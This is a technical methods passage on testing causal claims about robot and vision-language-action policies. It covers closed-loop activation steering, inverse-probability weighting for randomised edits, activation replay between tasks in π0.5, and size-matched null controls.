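Foot placement is clearly the hardest to replace. The other losses in survival are difficult to interpret because each comes from one training run, and survival had a standard deviation of 1.15 points across three runs of the full policy. If the retrained policies vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and only the loss for foot placement is much larger than that.

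An average over directions can also hide opposite effects. Without adjustable foot placement, the sideways push that the robot survived half the time was about 1 m/s smaller, but the equivalent downward push was 0.31 m/s larger. All five retrained policies survived every trial without a push, so a test of ordinary walking would have shown no effect.

The researchers did not overwrite the commands of the finished policy, so these numbers do not measure how much the retraining compensated. If overwriting the finished policy's foot-placement commands had cut survival to 40%, retraining would have recovered 26.6 of the 37.4 lost percentage points. The finished policy would then depend heavily on these commands, even though a policy could do the task fairly well without them. The same comparison works for an internal component if the hook is active throughout training in one policy and added only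 after training in the other.

### Edits whose strength depends on the robot's state

When the strength of an edit depends on what the robot is doing, the edit adds a second feedback loop around the network.

*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* calls its method CTRL-STEER. It selects ten neurons in OpenVLA whose output vectors resemble words for motion, and overwrites their activations with a value α. For an error e, the target height or speed minus the measured one, a standard PID controller sets

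α = 4e + 0.5 · (sum of errors so far) + (change in e since the last step)

and limits α to between 0 and 20. In a second version, a small policy sets a separate value for each neuron. Its training rewards both the desired motion and success at the task.

The table averages the results for speed over the four LIBERO suites.

| Value written to the neurons | Success rate | Average hand speed |
|---|---|---|
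| No edit | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Fixed at 5 | 71.6% | 14.4 cm/s |
| Fixed at 10 | 57.9% | 14.1 cm/s |
| Fixed at 20 | 1.9% | 12.3 cm/s |
| PID controller | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Learned controller | 76.1% | 14.2 cm/s |

Both controllers avoid the collapse caused by a fixed value of 20, but neither makes the arm noticeably faster. The researchers point out that pauses for grasping lower the average speed, but their alternative measure, which counts only fast motion, also barely changes. The PID controller may therefore have preserved success mainly by using weaker edits. Recording the values from one rollout and replaying them in another with a different start would test whether the timing matters, because the edits would be the same but would no longer respond to the robot's state.

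CLAE (closed-loop affine activation editing) has a much clearer effect. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*. They start with a trained policy that flies a group of quadrotors to their goals, and express one of its layers in SAE features. At every step, a second policy chooses a gain m and an offset c for each selected feature z:

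z′ = m·z + c

The decoded result replaces the layer's activation, and the original weights stay fixed. Das and colleagues train the second policy with reinforcement learning in the full simulation, because the effect of an edit appears only after the robots move.

CLAE cut the error in following a prescribed velocity from 0.322 to 0.085 m/s, while 98.7% of episodes remained collision-free. Adding one feature direction at a fixed strength reduced the error only to 0.305 m/s, and gains alone reduced it only to 0.318 m/s. Offsets alone reduced it to 0.129 m/s, but the share of collision-free episodes fell to 80.6%. In a separate test of formation flying, inserting the SAE without steering left performance almost unchanged, so the improvement in that test came from the edits.

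This shows that the features can be used effectively for control, but not that the original policy uses them for the same purpose, because the second policy receives information that the original lacks, such as the prescribed velocity. In one task, the second policy steers the quadrotors away from surveillance cameras, which were absent from the original training.

With either method, a log of edit strengths and outcomes can be misleading. A PID controller that regulates height makes stronger edits when the hand is low. The hand is low when it grasps an object, which is also when many attempts fail, so strong edits would coincide with failures even if they did no harm. Each edit also changes where the hand goes next, which affects the strength of later edits. Comparing whole methods over rollouts from the same starting states avoids this problem, but it measures only the effect of the whole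 method, not of any particular edit.

### Randomise the edit at each policy call

Neuroscientists face the same problem in closed-loop optogenetics, where they switch genetically modified neurons on or off with light depending on what an animal is doing. In *Causal Inference in the Closed-Loop*, Levis, Loewinger and Pereira (2024) propose making each stimulation partly random, recording its probability, and using that probability to correct the analysis. The probability may depend on the animal's state and history.

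Suppose a robot makes two policy calls. The hook edits the first call at random, with a probability of 50%, and this edit raises the robot's chance of becoming unstable from 20% to 60%. The hook then edits the second call with a probability of 80% if the robot is unstable and 20% if it is steady. Without the second edit, steady robots succeed 80% of the time and unstable ones 40%. The second edit raises both rates by 10 percentage points. The table shows the expected results of 1,000 rollouts, with successes in brackets.

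| Edited calls | Steady | Unstable | Raw success | Weighted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 320 (256) | 20 (8) | 77.6% | 72% |
| Second only | 80 (72) | 80 (40) | 70.0% | 82% |
| First only | 160 (128) | 60 (24) | 69.1% | 56% |
| Both | 40 (36) | 240 (120) | 55.7% | 66% |

The second edit helps every kind of robot, but it seems harmful in the raw data because unstable robots receive it more often. Robots with the edit succeed 60.9% of the time, and those without it succeed 74.3% of the time.

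Comparing only robots in the same state corrects this error but creates another. The first edit does all its damage by making robots unstable, so it makes no difference among steady robots or among unstable ones. An ordinary regression that includes the state would therefore miss its effect. The comparison can also mix the edit's effect with that of an unrecorded cause. If slippery floors also make robots unstable, for example, unstable robots without the first edit are more likely to be on slippery floors than those with it.

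Levis and colleagues instead weight each rollout by the inverse of the probability of the edits it received:

weight = 1 / (probability of the first choice × probability of the second choice)

For the 60 unstable robots with only the first edit, this is 1/(0.5 × 0.2) = 10. For the 160 steady ones it is 1/(0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5. The weighted counts are 600 and 400, which are the proportions that the first edit alone produces. The weighted successes are 240 and 320, so the success rate is 56%. A marginal structural model then describes the weighted averages in terms of the edits alone:

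success rate = 0.72 − 0.16A₁ + 0.10A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are 1 if the hook edits that call and 0 otherwise. The model recovers the harm of the first edit, including its effect through the robot's state, as well as the benefit of the second.

The method requires a record of everything that the edit probabilities depend on. It also requires every choice being compared to have some chance of occurring in every state, a condition statisticians call positivity. A PID controller violates this condition because the state and past errors fully determine the edit's strength. If an unstable robot always receives the edit, there are no data on what happens without it. One remedy is to apply the controller's value with, say, 80% probability at each call and otherwise leave the activation unchanged.

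Sometimes the edit makes sense only in certain states, such as when the gripper touches an object. Levis and colleagues then compare two rules, "edit whenever possible" and "never edit", which gives the average effect over all states. For a single call, an edit that adds 20 points during contact has an average effect of 6 points if the gripper is in contact 30% of the time.

Effects are harder to estimate in long rollouts. If a fair coin decides whether to edit at each of ten calls, any particular sequence of edits occurs on average once in 1,024 rollouts, and a few heavily weighted rollouts can dominate the estimate. Levis and colleagues therefore model only the last few decisions and average over the earlier ones as they occurred, so the estimate depends partly on how often the experiment applied the earlier edits.

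Levis and colleagues tried this on data from mice that received dopamine stimulation during 75% of the occurrences of a chosen pose. Total pose counts did not differ significantly between stimulated and control mice for any of the six poses. In the sequence analysis, a single opportunity for stimulation had a significant short-term effect on five of them. They also construct an example in which stimulation has a large immediate effect but both groups have the same average outcome, because stimulation pushes the behaviour and the animal's later state in opposite directions. The average can be misleading in the same way when a robot's feedback compensates for an edit.

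In a simulator, researchers can often avoid the weights by running each sequence of edits as paired rollouts from a state saved just before a policy call. This isn't possible on a physical robot, so it is worth planning before the first trial to randomise the edit and record its probability.

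## A worked case: replaying one task's activations during another

A robot that has learned to put a can of soup in a basket may have learned to find the basket, or only to move to where the basket stood during training. Grant and colleagues describe a fine-tuned policy that drops the soup off the table when they move the basket five centimetres. They record activations while a policy performs one task and write them into the policy while it attempts another. If the activations represent a goal, such as picking up a bowl, the robot should look for the bowl in the new scene. If they encode a path, the robot should repeat the old path. Grant and colleagues conclude that the policies hold "coordinate-bound motor programs", meaning paths tied to fixed positions in the workspace.

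### The edit

For π0.5, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the policy successfully on task A, the donor run. At every step, store the residual stream after layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, at all 50 action positions.
2. Start a rollout in the scene of task B, with B's instruction.
3. At every step, overwrite the same layers and positions with the values stored at that step of the donor run.
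4. If the rollout outlasts the recording, stop editing and let the policy continue.

The last step applied to fewer than 5% of the cross-task episodes. In the terms used earlier, this is a held edit at full strength whose replacement values come from a donor run.

### What the policy can still see

The π0.5 expert has 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17, so the edit covers the last two. According to Black and colleagues, the images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings enter the vision-language backbone, and the expert accesses them through attention to the backbone. After layer 17, a linear projection turns that layer's output into the direction for the next flow step, with no further input from the scene.

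Overwriting the output of layer 17 therefore deletes all the information the expert has extracted from the current scene. This makes the edit at layer 16 redundant, because anything layer 17 computes from it is overwritten too. The cameras still deliver images, but the commands no longer depend on them, so the policy runs open-loop and replays recorded behavior.

Similarly, in the landmark example, copying the last layer's output at the final position from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt necessarily makes the model answer "Paris", regardless of how the model stores landmarks.

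### Why the noise must match

The commands still depend on one thing in the current run, the starting noise. As noted earlier, any mismatch with the donor's noise carries over in full to the action. This happens because the policy adds ten small steps to whatever noise it starts from:

action = noise + 0.1 · (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₀)

Normally each direction v depends on the current noisy chunk, so the network can steer different starting noise towards a suitable action. When layer 17 is overwritten, all ten directions come from the donor run and cannot adapt to the current chunk.

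Suppose one coordinate of the donor run started at 0.8 and ended at 0.2, so its ten steps add up to −0.6. If the new run starts at −0.5, the same steps take it to −1.1 instead of 0.2.

The errors that Grant and colleagues measured were large, in line with the root-mean-square distance of √14, or about 3.7, between two independent draws of standard noise in the seven coordinates of one action. On a physical arm, the noise mismatch weakened the override and exaggerated the gripper commands, so they reused the donor's noise there.

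Moving the edit to an earlier layer does not remove the problem. The current noise enters the expert only through the 50 action positions, so overwriting all of them at any layer keeps it from reaching later layers. Control runs should also use the donor's noise, so they differ from the main condition only in the activations.

### The override rate

To score an episode, Grant and colleagues compare the injected robot's actions with those of an ordinary run of each task:

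Δ = cos(injected, task A) − cos(injected, task B)

They treat values of Δ between −0.05 and 0.05 as ties and exclude them. The override rate is the share of the remaining cases with Δ above 0.05. They write the formula for single time steps, but their counts and confidence intervals are for episodes. A second version of the rate keeps the ties and counts every case with Δ above zero.

| Policy | Episodes | Success at task B | Override, ties excluded | Override, ties included |
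|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 39.5% (actions), 52.8% (hand velocity) |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% (no tie band) |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% (hand velocity) |

Success at task B is close to zero for every policy, so it doesn't show whether the robot is doing task A or nothing useful. Success can also fall sharply without an injection. On LIBERO's goal suite, giving π0.5 another task's instruction alone reduced success from 91.5% to zero.

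An edit with no effect should have an override rate near 0%, because the robot continues with task B. An edit that only scrambles the commands should have a rate of about 50% when ties count, because random actions are equally likely to resemble task A or task B. The rates for GR00T and SmolVLA in the fourth column are much closer to what scrambling would produce than to what a takeover by task A would produce.

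For X-VLA, the result depends on how ties are counted. When the score compares actions, 60% of cases are ties. Of the remaining cases, 99.8% favour task A, which is 39.5% of all cases.

GR00T's fall from 57.0% to 6.7% has a different cause. The lower figure is based on the velocity of the robot's hand instead of its commands, includes ties, and covers only the 180 episodes with saved trajectories. Ties are 5.6% of those episodes, too few to matter much. The missing episodes can't explain the fall either. The higher figure corresponds to 154 overrides in 270 episodes. Even if all 90 missing episodes were overrides, the other 180 would still include 64, or 36%. Most of the fall must come from switching from commands to hand motion. The injected GR00T often issues commands that resemble task A's, but its hand rarely moves the way it does in task A.

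The 52.1% for SmolVLA is the average of two experiments, 78.6% from injecting into its action expert and 25.6% from injecting into its vision-language pathway. Only the first is comparable with the π0.5 result, and even then the edits differ, because the SmolVLA hook overwrites only what one block adds to the stream. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its expert alternates between reading the scene and processing actions, but a weaker edit would also produce it. Their project page lists displacements of 15.8% and 9.0% for the same two pathways, so the figures depend heavily on the scoring here too.

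Comparing whole paths gives a somewhat lower rate for π0.5. Dynamic time warping measures the distance between two paths after stretching them in time to align them. By this measure, the hand's path was closer to task A's in 90.7% of episodes on the goal suite and 86.4% on the spatial suite, but in only 45.8% of 24 episodes on the long tasks. Grant and colleagues think injection cuts the long rollouts short, which makes them look more like the shorter task B runs. Unmatched noise is another possible explanation, because its effect on the hand's position can build up over a long replay.

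### What the simulated controls rule out

The controls for π0.5 rule out several explanations, but most of these controls would give the same results if the robot were replaying recorded actions.

| Condition | Episodes that followed task A | Expected from replayed actions |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | 1 of 54 | The robot does task B |
| Random direction of the same size | 45.5% of 200 | Random motion, so about 50% |
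| Donor steps in shuffled order | 47 of 54 | A high rate if the actions share an average direction |
| Half strength | 34 of 35 | Depends on how far the live half corrects the motion |
| A tenth of the fine-tuning data | 54 of 54 | No change |

The random-direction control rules out the possibility that the override is a general reaction to a large disturbance. Both the donor activations and the random ones lie far outside the policy's normal range, but only the donor activations produce task A's motion. The control does not show what the donor activations represent, because recorded motor commands would also perform task A, while random ones would not.

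On the goal suite, the robot still completed task B in 30% of the random-direction episodes, which is odd because the edit should have cut the policy off from the live scene. Most likely, the unedited policy finished the task after the recording ended, but the hook may also have left some live information in place. Recording the step at which each success occurred would settle this.

Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations, and the injection overrode task B in every episode at all three sizes. They predict that more diverse training data should make a policy harder to override. Diversity can't make much difference with this edit, because even a policy that finds objects perfectly would repeat the donor's actions if a hook overwrote its last layer, so the test cannot produce evidence against the hypothesis.

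Blending the donor activations with the live ones keeps the loop partly closed, since the live share still responds to the cameras. The robot followed task A in none of 35 episodes with no donor activations, 4 with a 25% donor share, 34 with 50%, and all 35 with 75% or 100%. The 25% share already cut success at task B from 34 episodes to 19.

This is the strongest of the simulated expert controls against the open-loop objection, because at half strength the policy had some ability to correct its path and still followed task A. But all tasks in the goal suite share one scene, so task A's object is roughly where it was during the recording. The robot would therefore go to the same place whether it looked for the object or headed for the old coordinates. The 35 episodes also come from only seven task pairs, each with a single donor run.

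The cosine with task A's actions was 0.705 at half strength and 0.551 at full strength. An exact replay would give 1. The stronger edit may have produced a poorer copy because these runs used unmatched noise, which the live half of the network can partly remove but a full overwrite cannot. The full-strength episodes still count as overrides because their cosine with task B's actions was lower, at 0.147.

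### Aligning the donor run in time

Copying activations by step number assumes that the two tasks reach each stage of the movement at the same step. If the donor run grasps at step 40 and task B normally grasps at step 60, the hook writes lifting activations at step 50, when the hand should still be approaching the object.

Grant and colleagues corrected for this with dynamic time warping on the hand's path. The method matches each step of an ordinary task B run with a donor step at a similar stage, repeating or skipping donor steps as needed. With this alignment, 94.4% of 54 episodes on the goal suite followed task A, compared with 100% when they copied activations by step number. Aligning on the gripper's phase gave 83.3%, and shuffling the donor steps gave 87.0%.

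The alignment left the order unchanged for five of the nine task pairs, so this was a mild test. On three other checkpoints, where the alignment changed about 70% of the injected steps, the override rate fell to 67–69%. Shuffling the steps gave 70–72%, so alignment did no better than random order.

One would expect this from an open loop. The simulated policy's actions are relative movements, so their sum determines where the hand ends up. If ten donor steps of 1 cm bring the hand to a bowl and the alignment stretches them to fifteen, the hand travels 15 cm and overshoots, whereas a policy acting on current observations of the bowl would stop in time.

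The shuffled runs also expose a weakness in the override rate. A robot can't grasp and place an object by making the movements in random order, yet up to 87% of shuffled episodes count as following task A. The rate mostly reflects whether the actions lean towards task A on average, so a high value does not show that the robot carried out the task.

Alignment matters more if the edit leaves the loop closed. In that case, the recording should be aligned to the live rollout, for example by starting each stage of the recording when the gripper touches an object.

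### Injecting a goal into the vision-language pathway

Another experiment edits the backbone instead of the action expert. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words of the same length, so nothing in the policy's input indicated which of several tasks to do. They then added a single direction to the instruction positions at layer 2 of π0.5's backbone. The direction was the average difference between the activations under the true instruction and under the filler.

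| Edit, with filler as the instruction | π0.5 successes at the chosen task |
|---|---|
| None | 12 of 150 |
| Direction for the chosen task | 113 of 150 |
| Random direction of the same size | 6 of 150 |
| Direction for another task | 2 of 150 |
| No edit, true instruction restored | 139 of 150 |

Here the expert still receives the live images and computes its own actions, so feedback works as usual. The test measures success at a chosen task, which is less likely to happen by accident than a shift in the right direction. Similar edits worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but not in OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language pathway. *Task Reconstruction and Extrapolation for π0* (2025) reports that a related edit to π0's text activations raised success on 20 recombined tasks from 9% to 83%.

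These experiments support the claim that activations carry a goal more strongly than the expert injection supports the claim of a stored path. They do not test whether the goal is an object or a place, because the objects were in the same positions as when the researchers recorded the activations.

### Trials on a physical arm

Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks for a UR10e, an industrial arm. The model succeeded in 160 of 210 unedited trials. They then exchanged activations between the task of putting a plush toy in a bowl and the task of stacking a grey block on a blue one. The table shows how often the arm performed the injected task.

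| Condition | Stacking injected, toy instruction | Toy injected, stacking instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Donor activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random direction of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In all eight failures in the toy task, the arm reached for the toy, failed to grasp it, and then turned to something else. By then the recording had presumably run out and the live policy had taken over, since a replay would have continued to the bowl with an empty hand.

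In the next test, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its place in the donor run. In 50 of 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its gripper on air. When the researchers swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong order. Moving an object about a centimetre was enough to make a grasp fail.

These striking results follow directly from the edit. Because the last layer is overwritten and the noise is matched, the arm receives exactly the same commands as in the donor run. An industrial arm that repeats recorded commands from the same starting pose goes to the same place, whether or not the object is still there. The score of 50 out of 50 therefore confirms that the hook works and the arm is repeatable. A policy with excellent scene understanding would have had the same score.

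The comparison with the unedited policy is more informative and supports the opposite conclusion. Given task A's instruction and no injection, the arm reached for the displaced object. Grant and colleagues take this to mean that the coordinate locking is part of the injected program. But that program was recorded from a policy that adjusts to the object's position when it has visual input.

The term "absolute coordinates" is also too strong, because the simulated commands are relative movements. They bring the arm to a recorded position only if it starts from the recorded pose. If it starts 5 cm to the left, it ends about 5 cm to the left. A program tied to workspace coordinates would correct for the different start, but that requires the joint readings that the edit cuts off.

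### Do unedited policies go to remembered places?

The conclusion could still be right for other reasons. Fine-tuned policies do break down when objects move. *Affordance Field Intervention* (2025) reports that π0 succeeded in 15% of trials when a target was shifted 10 cm along one axis, and in 5% when it was shifted 15 cm. Grant and colleagues found a group of 25 consecutive random seeds on which π0.5 failed every time, although it succeeded on 23 and 20 of the 25 seeds in the neighbouring groups. They interpret this as brittleness around one arrangement of objects.

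However, a low success rate does not show whether the arm returned to the old position or followed the object and failed at an unfamiliar grasp. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) distinguishes these cases by classifying what π0.5 did in 381 rollouts with altered scenes or instructions. In 69% of them, it followed a familiar behaviour from its training.

The policy visually followed the target when the researchers moved it by 10 cm, but when they swapped two objects, it often went to the one now in the familiar place. In nine trials that combined both changes, the policy always tracked the shifted object in the familiar place instead of the one the instruction named.

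So π0.5 seems to use location to choose a target and vision to reach it. This fits the unedited UR10e policy's reach for the displaced object, and the finding in *Task Reconstruction and Extrapolation for π0* that VLA policies associate an object's name with where the object stood in the demonstrations. A fixed path to stored coordinates would explain the preference for a familiar place, but not the 10 cm correction. In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025), an adapted π0.5 also uses vision to correct its reach, following a block that a person moves.

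### Tests that keep the loop closed

None of the reported controls combines a donor edit, a live view of the scene and a displaced object. The following experiments would.

1. **Check whether the loop is open.** Keep the injection and the noise fixed, and run the policy once on the real camera images and once on images of a different scene. If the two actions are identical, the edit has cut off the scene. This takes two policy calls and belongs before any rollout.
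2. **Replay the recorded actions without the network.** For the last-layer edit with matched noise, the algebra already gives the answer. For any other edit, this baseline shows how much of the result a recording alone would produce.
3. **Inject at earlier layers and move the object.** Overwrite only the action positions after layer 5, 9 or 13, say, so that the remaining layers can still read the live images. If the arm keeps going to the old position while those layers demonstrably respond to the images, the case for stored coordinates becomes much stronger. If it shifts towards the object, the activations carry something closer to a goal.
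4. **Repeat the goal edit in the backbone with the object displaced.** The policy then has to find the object with its feedback intact. Moving the object to a new place and putting another in the old one would separate object from location.

Grant and colleagues already have some of the relevant evidence. In π0.5, they injected only at layer 16, which leaves one layer that can read the scene, but they report only the success rate at task B (1.3% on the goal suite), not where the arm went. In OpenVLA-OFT, they injected at layers throughout the network. Those runs help answer the question only if the hook did not overwrite the image positions, because in a single-stack policy, overwriting the whole sequence at any layer cuts off access to the scene.

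They also propose moving the entire simulated scene rigidly, to distinguish coordinates fixed in the workspace from coordinates relative to the scene. The current edit would produce the same commands wherever the scene was placed, so the test could distinguish the two only if the injection let the policy detect that the scene had moved.

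## Decide how strong a causal claim the results allow

In the trials on the physical UR10e arm, the injected activations decided what the arm did, but they did not show that the policy stores paths as workspace coordinates. An edit can have a large, repeatable effect and still support only a modest claim. Suppose researchers have found a feature that seems to make a robot lift a bowl. They might claim, in rising order of strength:

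1. **The edit changes behaviour here.** Zeroing the feature makes this policy fail more often in these scenes.
2. **The component is necessary.** The policy cannot reliably lift the bowl without what the feature contributes.
3. **The component is sufficient.** Activating the feature makes the robot lift the bowl when it otherwise would not.
4. **The component carries a particular variable.** The feature represents, say, how high to lift, and later layers use it for that purpose.
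5. **The mechanism is general.** It also operates in other tasks, other robots and policies from other training runs.

The order is only a rough guide, because necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. In the leaning robot with two 0.6 units, either unit alone keeps the robot upright, so each is sufficient and neither is necessary. A power supply is necessary for every movement, but it is not sufficient to produce any of them.

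Showing that a network contains some information does not support even the weakest of these claims. Grant and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the late layers of each language-capable policy, and the classifiers identified the type of prompt the policy had received with over 99% accuracy. Yet π0.5 did not act on this information. When told *not* to do a task, it still did the task in 96.7% of 30 rollouts, compared with 86.7% under the normal instruction.

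### Necessity and edits of the same size

To claim that an edit changes behaviour, a researcher needs a working hook and an effect in paired rollouts that exceeds the noise floor. To claim necessity, the researcher also needs to rule out that any disturbance of that size at that site would have made the robot fail.

Jin and colleagues tested this in layer 17 of the π0.5 action expert and layer 31 of OpenVLA, on 20 tasks with ten starting states each. They scaled the top-ranked SAE feature for each task to 0.6 of its normal activation. In the control rollouts, they instead moved the activation in another direction, at every step by the same distance that the SAE edit would have moved it. One control used a PCA component, a direction along which the activations vary strongly. Another used the direction from the average activation outside event windows to the average inside them.

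| Direction edited | π0.5 expert, layer 17 | OpenVLA, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.0% | 72.0% |
| Selected SAE feature | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| PCA direction | 79.5% | 73.0% |
| Single activation coordinate | 83.0% | 71.0% |
| Independent component (ICA) | 84.0% | 73.0% |
| Random direction | 89.0% | 70.5% |
| Difference in means | 90.5% | 72.5% |

In π0.5, the random edit alone causes a 10-point drop, so the size of the edit could account for almost half of the SAE feature's 22-point effect. The other 12 points are evidence that the direction matters. But the PCA direction causes nearly as large a drop as the SAE feature, and their confidence intervals overlap. The result therefore supports the claim that the policy depends on some directions more than others at this layer, but does not show that the SAE found a uniquely important one.

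The random control is stricter than its name suggests, because Jin and colleagues generated 64 random directions and chose among them with the same event-aligned ranking they used for the SAE features. This is good practice, since comparing the best of many features with an unselected direction would give the feature an advantage that came only from selection.

The intervals also suggest that a few tasks may account for most of the failures. For the PCA direction, the 95% interval is 78.5% to 80%, whereas 200 independent rollouts would give about 74% to 85%. Resampling within tasks would produce the narrower interval if four of the 20 tasks failed every time and one other task failed once. If so, the interval is informative about these 20 tasks but much less informative about new ones.

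No edit, including the one to the selected feature, moved OpenVLA outside the interval for the unedited policy, so there was no effect to attribute to the edit's size or direction. Scaling to 0.6 removes only 40% of the feature's contribution, whereas fully zeroing the top five event-aligned features cut success by an average of 19.2 points in the earlier experiment. Repeating the comparison with full zeroing would test whether that drop depends on the direction.

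### A distribution of size-matched edits

One random edit is a poor control if the effects of random edits differ widely. Jin and colleagues zeroed three random features at layer 17, and one of them accounted for the whole average drop, as one did at layer 11. A conclusion can therefore depend heavily on which control the researcher draws.

It is better to compare the real edit with a distribution of edits of the same size, called a size-matched null distribution. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) builds one by shuffling the entries of the vector that an ablation adds to an activation. If the ablation adds (3, 0, −1), a shuffled version might add (0, −1, 3). The shuffled vector has the same length and is added at the same place, but it is unrelated to what the component computed. The *content effect* is the difference between the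 damage from the real ablation and the average damage from the shuffled versions.

They applied this to image classifiers. In MambaVision-T, which mixes attention with another kind of sequence-processing block, removing one particular block lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, more than removing any other. Shuffled edits at the same place lowered it by 1.29 points on average, so the network is simply sensitive to disturbances there, though researchers using a standard ablation study would conclude that the block was the most important. The method also found real content effects in DeiT-Small, a plain transformer, where removing the real contribution lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled edits did.

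Averaging over ten shuffles gave a much more reliable estimate than using one. For the first block of a third classifier, Swin-T, the estimated content effect was 1.65 points with a single shuffle and 0.32 when averaged over ten.

To ask whether the real edit is unusual among edits of its size, a researcher can rank it. If k of m random edits do at least as much damage as the real one, the one-sided p-value is

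p = (1 + k) / (m + 1)

With ten random edits, p cannot fall below 1/11, or about 0.09, however harmful the real edit is. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random edits. At 200 rollouts per edit, that is 3,800 control rollouts, which is feasible in simulation but rarely on hardware. An alternative is to draw a new random direction for each starting state. This estimates the average damage with no more rollouts than a single control, but it shows little about how much the damage varies between directions.

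Even with many controls, the random directions may be ones that the policy hardly uses, so almost any high-variance direction will look special beside them. The PCA result above is an example. A set of controls should therefore include high-variance directions as well as random ones.

The other problem comes from feedback, which Kousar and Zia did not face. Jin and colleagues matched the edit's length at every step, based on the robot's current state. Once the real and control rollouts diverge, the feature may be more active in one than in the other, in which case the total amount of editing differs. Researchers should therefore log the length of the added vector throughout both rollouts and report the totals.

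### Effects on other tasks

A size-matched control shows whether the direction matters, but the robot may need that direction for everything it does. To test whether a feature matters for a particular event, Jin and colleagues sampled 30 recurring events per model from LIBERO-10, the suite of long tasks. For each event, they suppressed the highest-scoring feature both on the task containing the event and on a different task. They did this by zeroing the feature in OpenVLA and scaling it to 0.7 in layer 11 of the π0.5 expert.

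| Policy | Drop on the target task | Drop on another task | 95% interval for the extra drop on the target task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 17.8 points | 17.3 points | −6.0 to 6.9 points |
| π0.5 expert | 24.0 points | 26.9 points | −7.3 to 1.6 points |

The features matter about as much for tasks that weren't used to select them as for the target task. For π0.5, any additional damage on the target task is unlikely to exceed 1.6 points, but the OpenVLA result doesn't rule out almost 7 points.

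Jin and colleagues suggest that the features take part in shared stages of manipulation, such as reaching and grasping. That is plausible, but edits that disrupt the policy in general would produce the same pattern, and this experiment had no size-matched control. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could add random edits of the same size on both tasks and record the stage at which each rollout fails. Editing a grasping feature should cause failures at the grasp in every task that has one and have little effect on a task such as pushing a button.

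### Evoking a behaviour

A component is sufficient for a behaviour if activating it produces that behaviour in a situation where the unedited policy would not. The rest of the network is still running, so the component is sufficient only given that background activity.

An early example is *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2022), which matched units in trained driving and locomotion policies to quantities describing the body's motion by comparing the frequencies at which they varied. A person could then activate the matched units to evoke manoeuvres without retraining the policy. Legged robots that had learned only to move forward could be made to perform other controllable motions. Ablation could not have shown this, because a policy that only walks forward has no other manoeuvres to remove.

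Adjusting a movement already under way is easier than evoking one. When the instruction was to put the bowl on the stove, amplifying feature 21 in the π0.5 expert had raised the bowl about 0.9 cm higher. Jin and colleagues then gave the policy an unrelated instruction that involved no manipulation and amplified the same feature. The bowl's maximum height fell by 4.1 cm compared with no edit (95% interval 1.1 to 7.1), but rose by 0.6 cm compared with the average of ten matched random features (interval −1.1 to 2.3).

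The fall probably occurred because both the real and the random edits disrupted some attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. Even with the unrelated instruction, the unedited policy put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 rollouts. So feature 21 influences how high the robot lifts, but amplifying it is not enough to start a lift, and Jin and colleagues do not claim that it is. Amplification multiplies whatever activation is present, so it is a weak test when a feature is barely active. Clamping the feature to a value recorded during a real lift would be a better test.

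Ahmed and colleagues used clamping, and their controls show how to support a claim of sufficiency. They held each feature at 1.5 times its largest recorded value, on a task they had not used to train the SAE or name its features. The clamps moved OpenVLA's arm in the named direction for twelve of fourteen motion concepts. For these twelve, clamping other active features to the same multiple, or adding a random vector of the same length, never raised the share of steps in the named direction by more than 8 percentage points.

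For the remaining two concepts, both downward movement, a single feature was only partly sufficient. It raised the share from 34% to 68% in one suite and from 35% to 54% in another. Combining the directions of all the features named for that movement raised the share to 100% in both suites, so this claim is best made about the group of features.

These clamps show that the features can produce the motion at an unusually high activation. Finding out how the policy produces it in ordinary operation requires clamps within the recorded range. Moving the arm down on every step is also far simpler than lifting a bowl, which takes a sequence of different actions that respond to the scene. Injecting another task's activations into the last layers can reproduce a whole task, but only because it replays the commands open-loop.

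### Change the fact and keep the rest

Suppose a researcher replaces an activation that seems to carry the colour of a cube, and the robot then picks a different cube. The replacement probably differs from the original in many ways besides colour, and any of these could have changed the outcome.

*Beyond Success Rate* addresses this by comparing two kinds of replacement for a record in a robot's memory. A *fact-preserving* replacement comes from another episode in which the relevant fact was the same, for example another episode with a red cube. A *fact-changing* replacement comes from an episode with a blue cube. Both bring in new incidental details. If the policy uses the colour, the fact-changing replacements should alter more outcomes:

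fact-specific effect = share changed by fact-changing swaps − share changed by fact-preserving swaps

On the Remember Color tasks, fact-changing swaps altered 14.2% of 388 outcomes, but fact-preserving swaps altered 13.1%, and the last-digit edit described earlier altered 11.9%. The 14.2% alone is therefore not evidence of memory for colour. Averaged over the two tasks, the fact-specific effect was 1.0 point, with a 90% interval from −2.3 to 4.4. Luo and colleagues had decided in advance to treat effects within 7.5 points as equivalent to none, and the result met that criterion.

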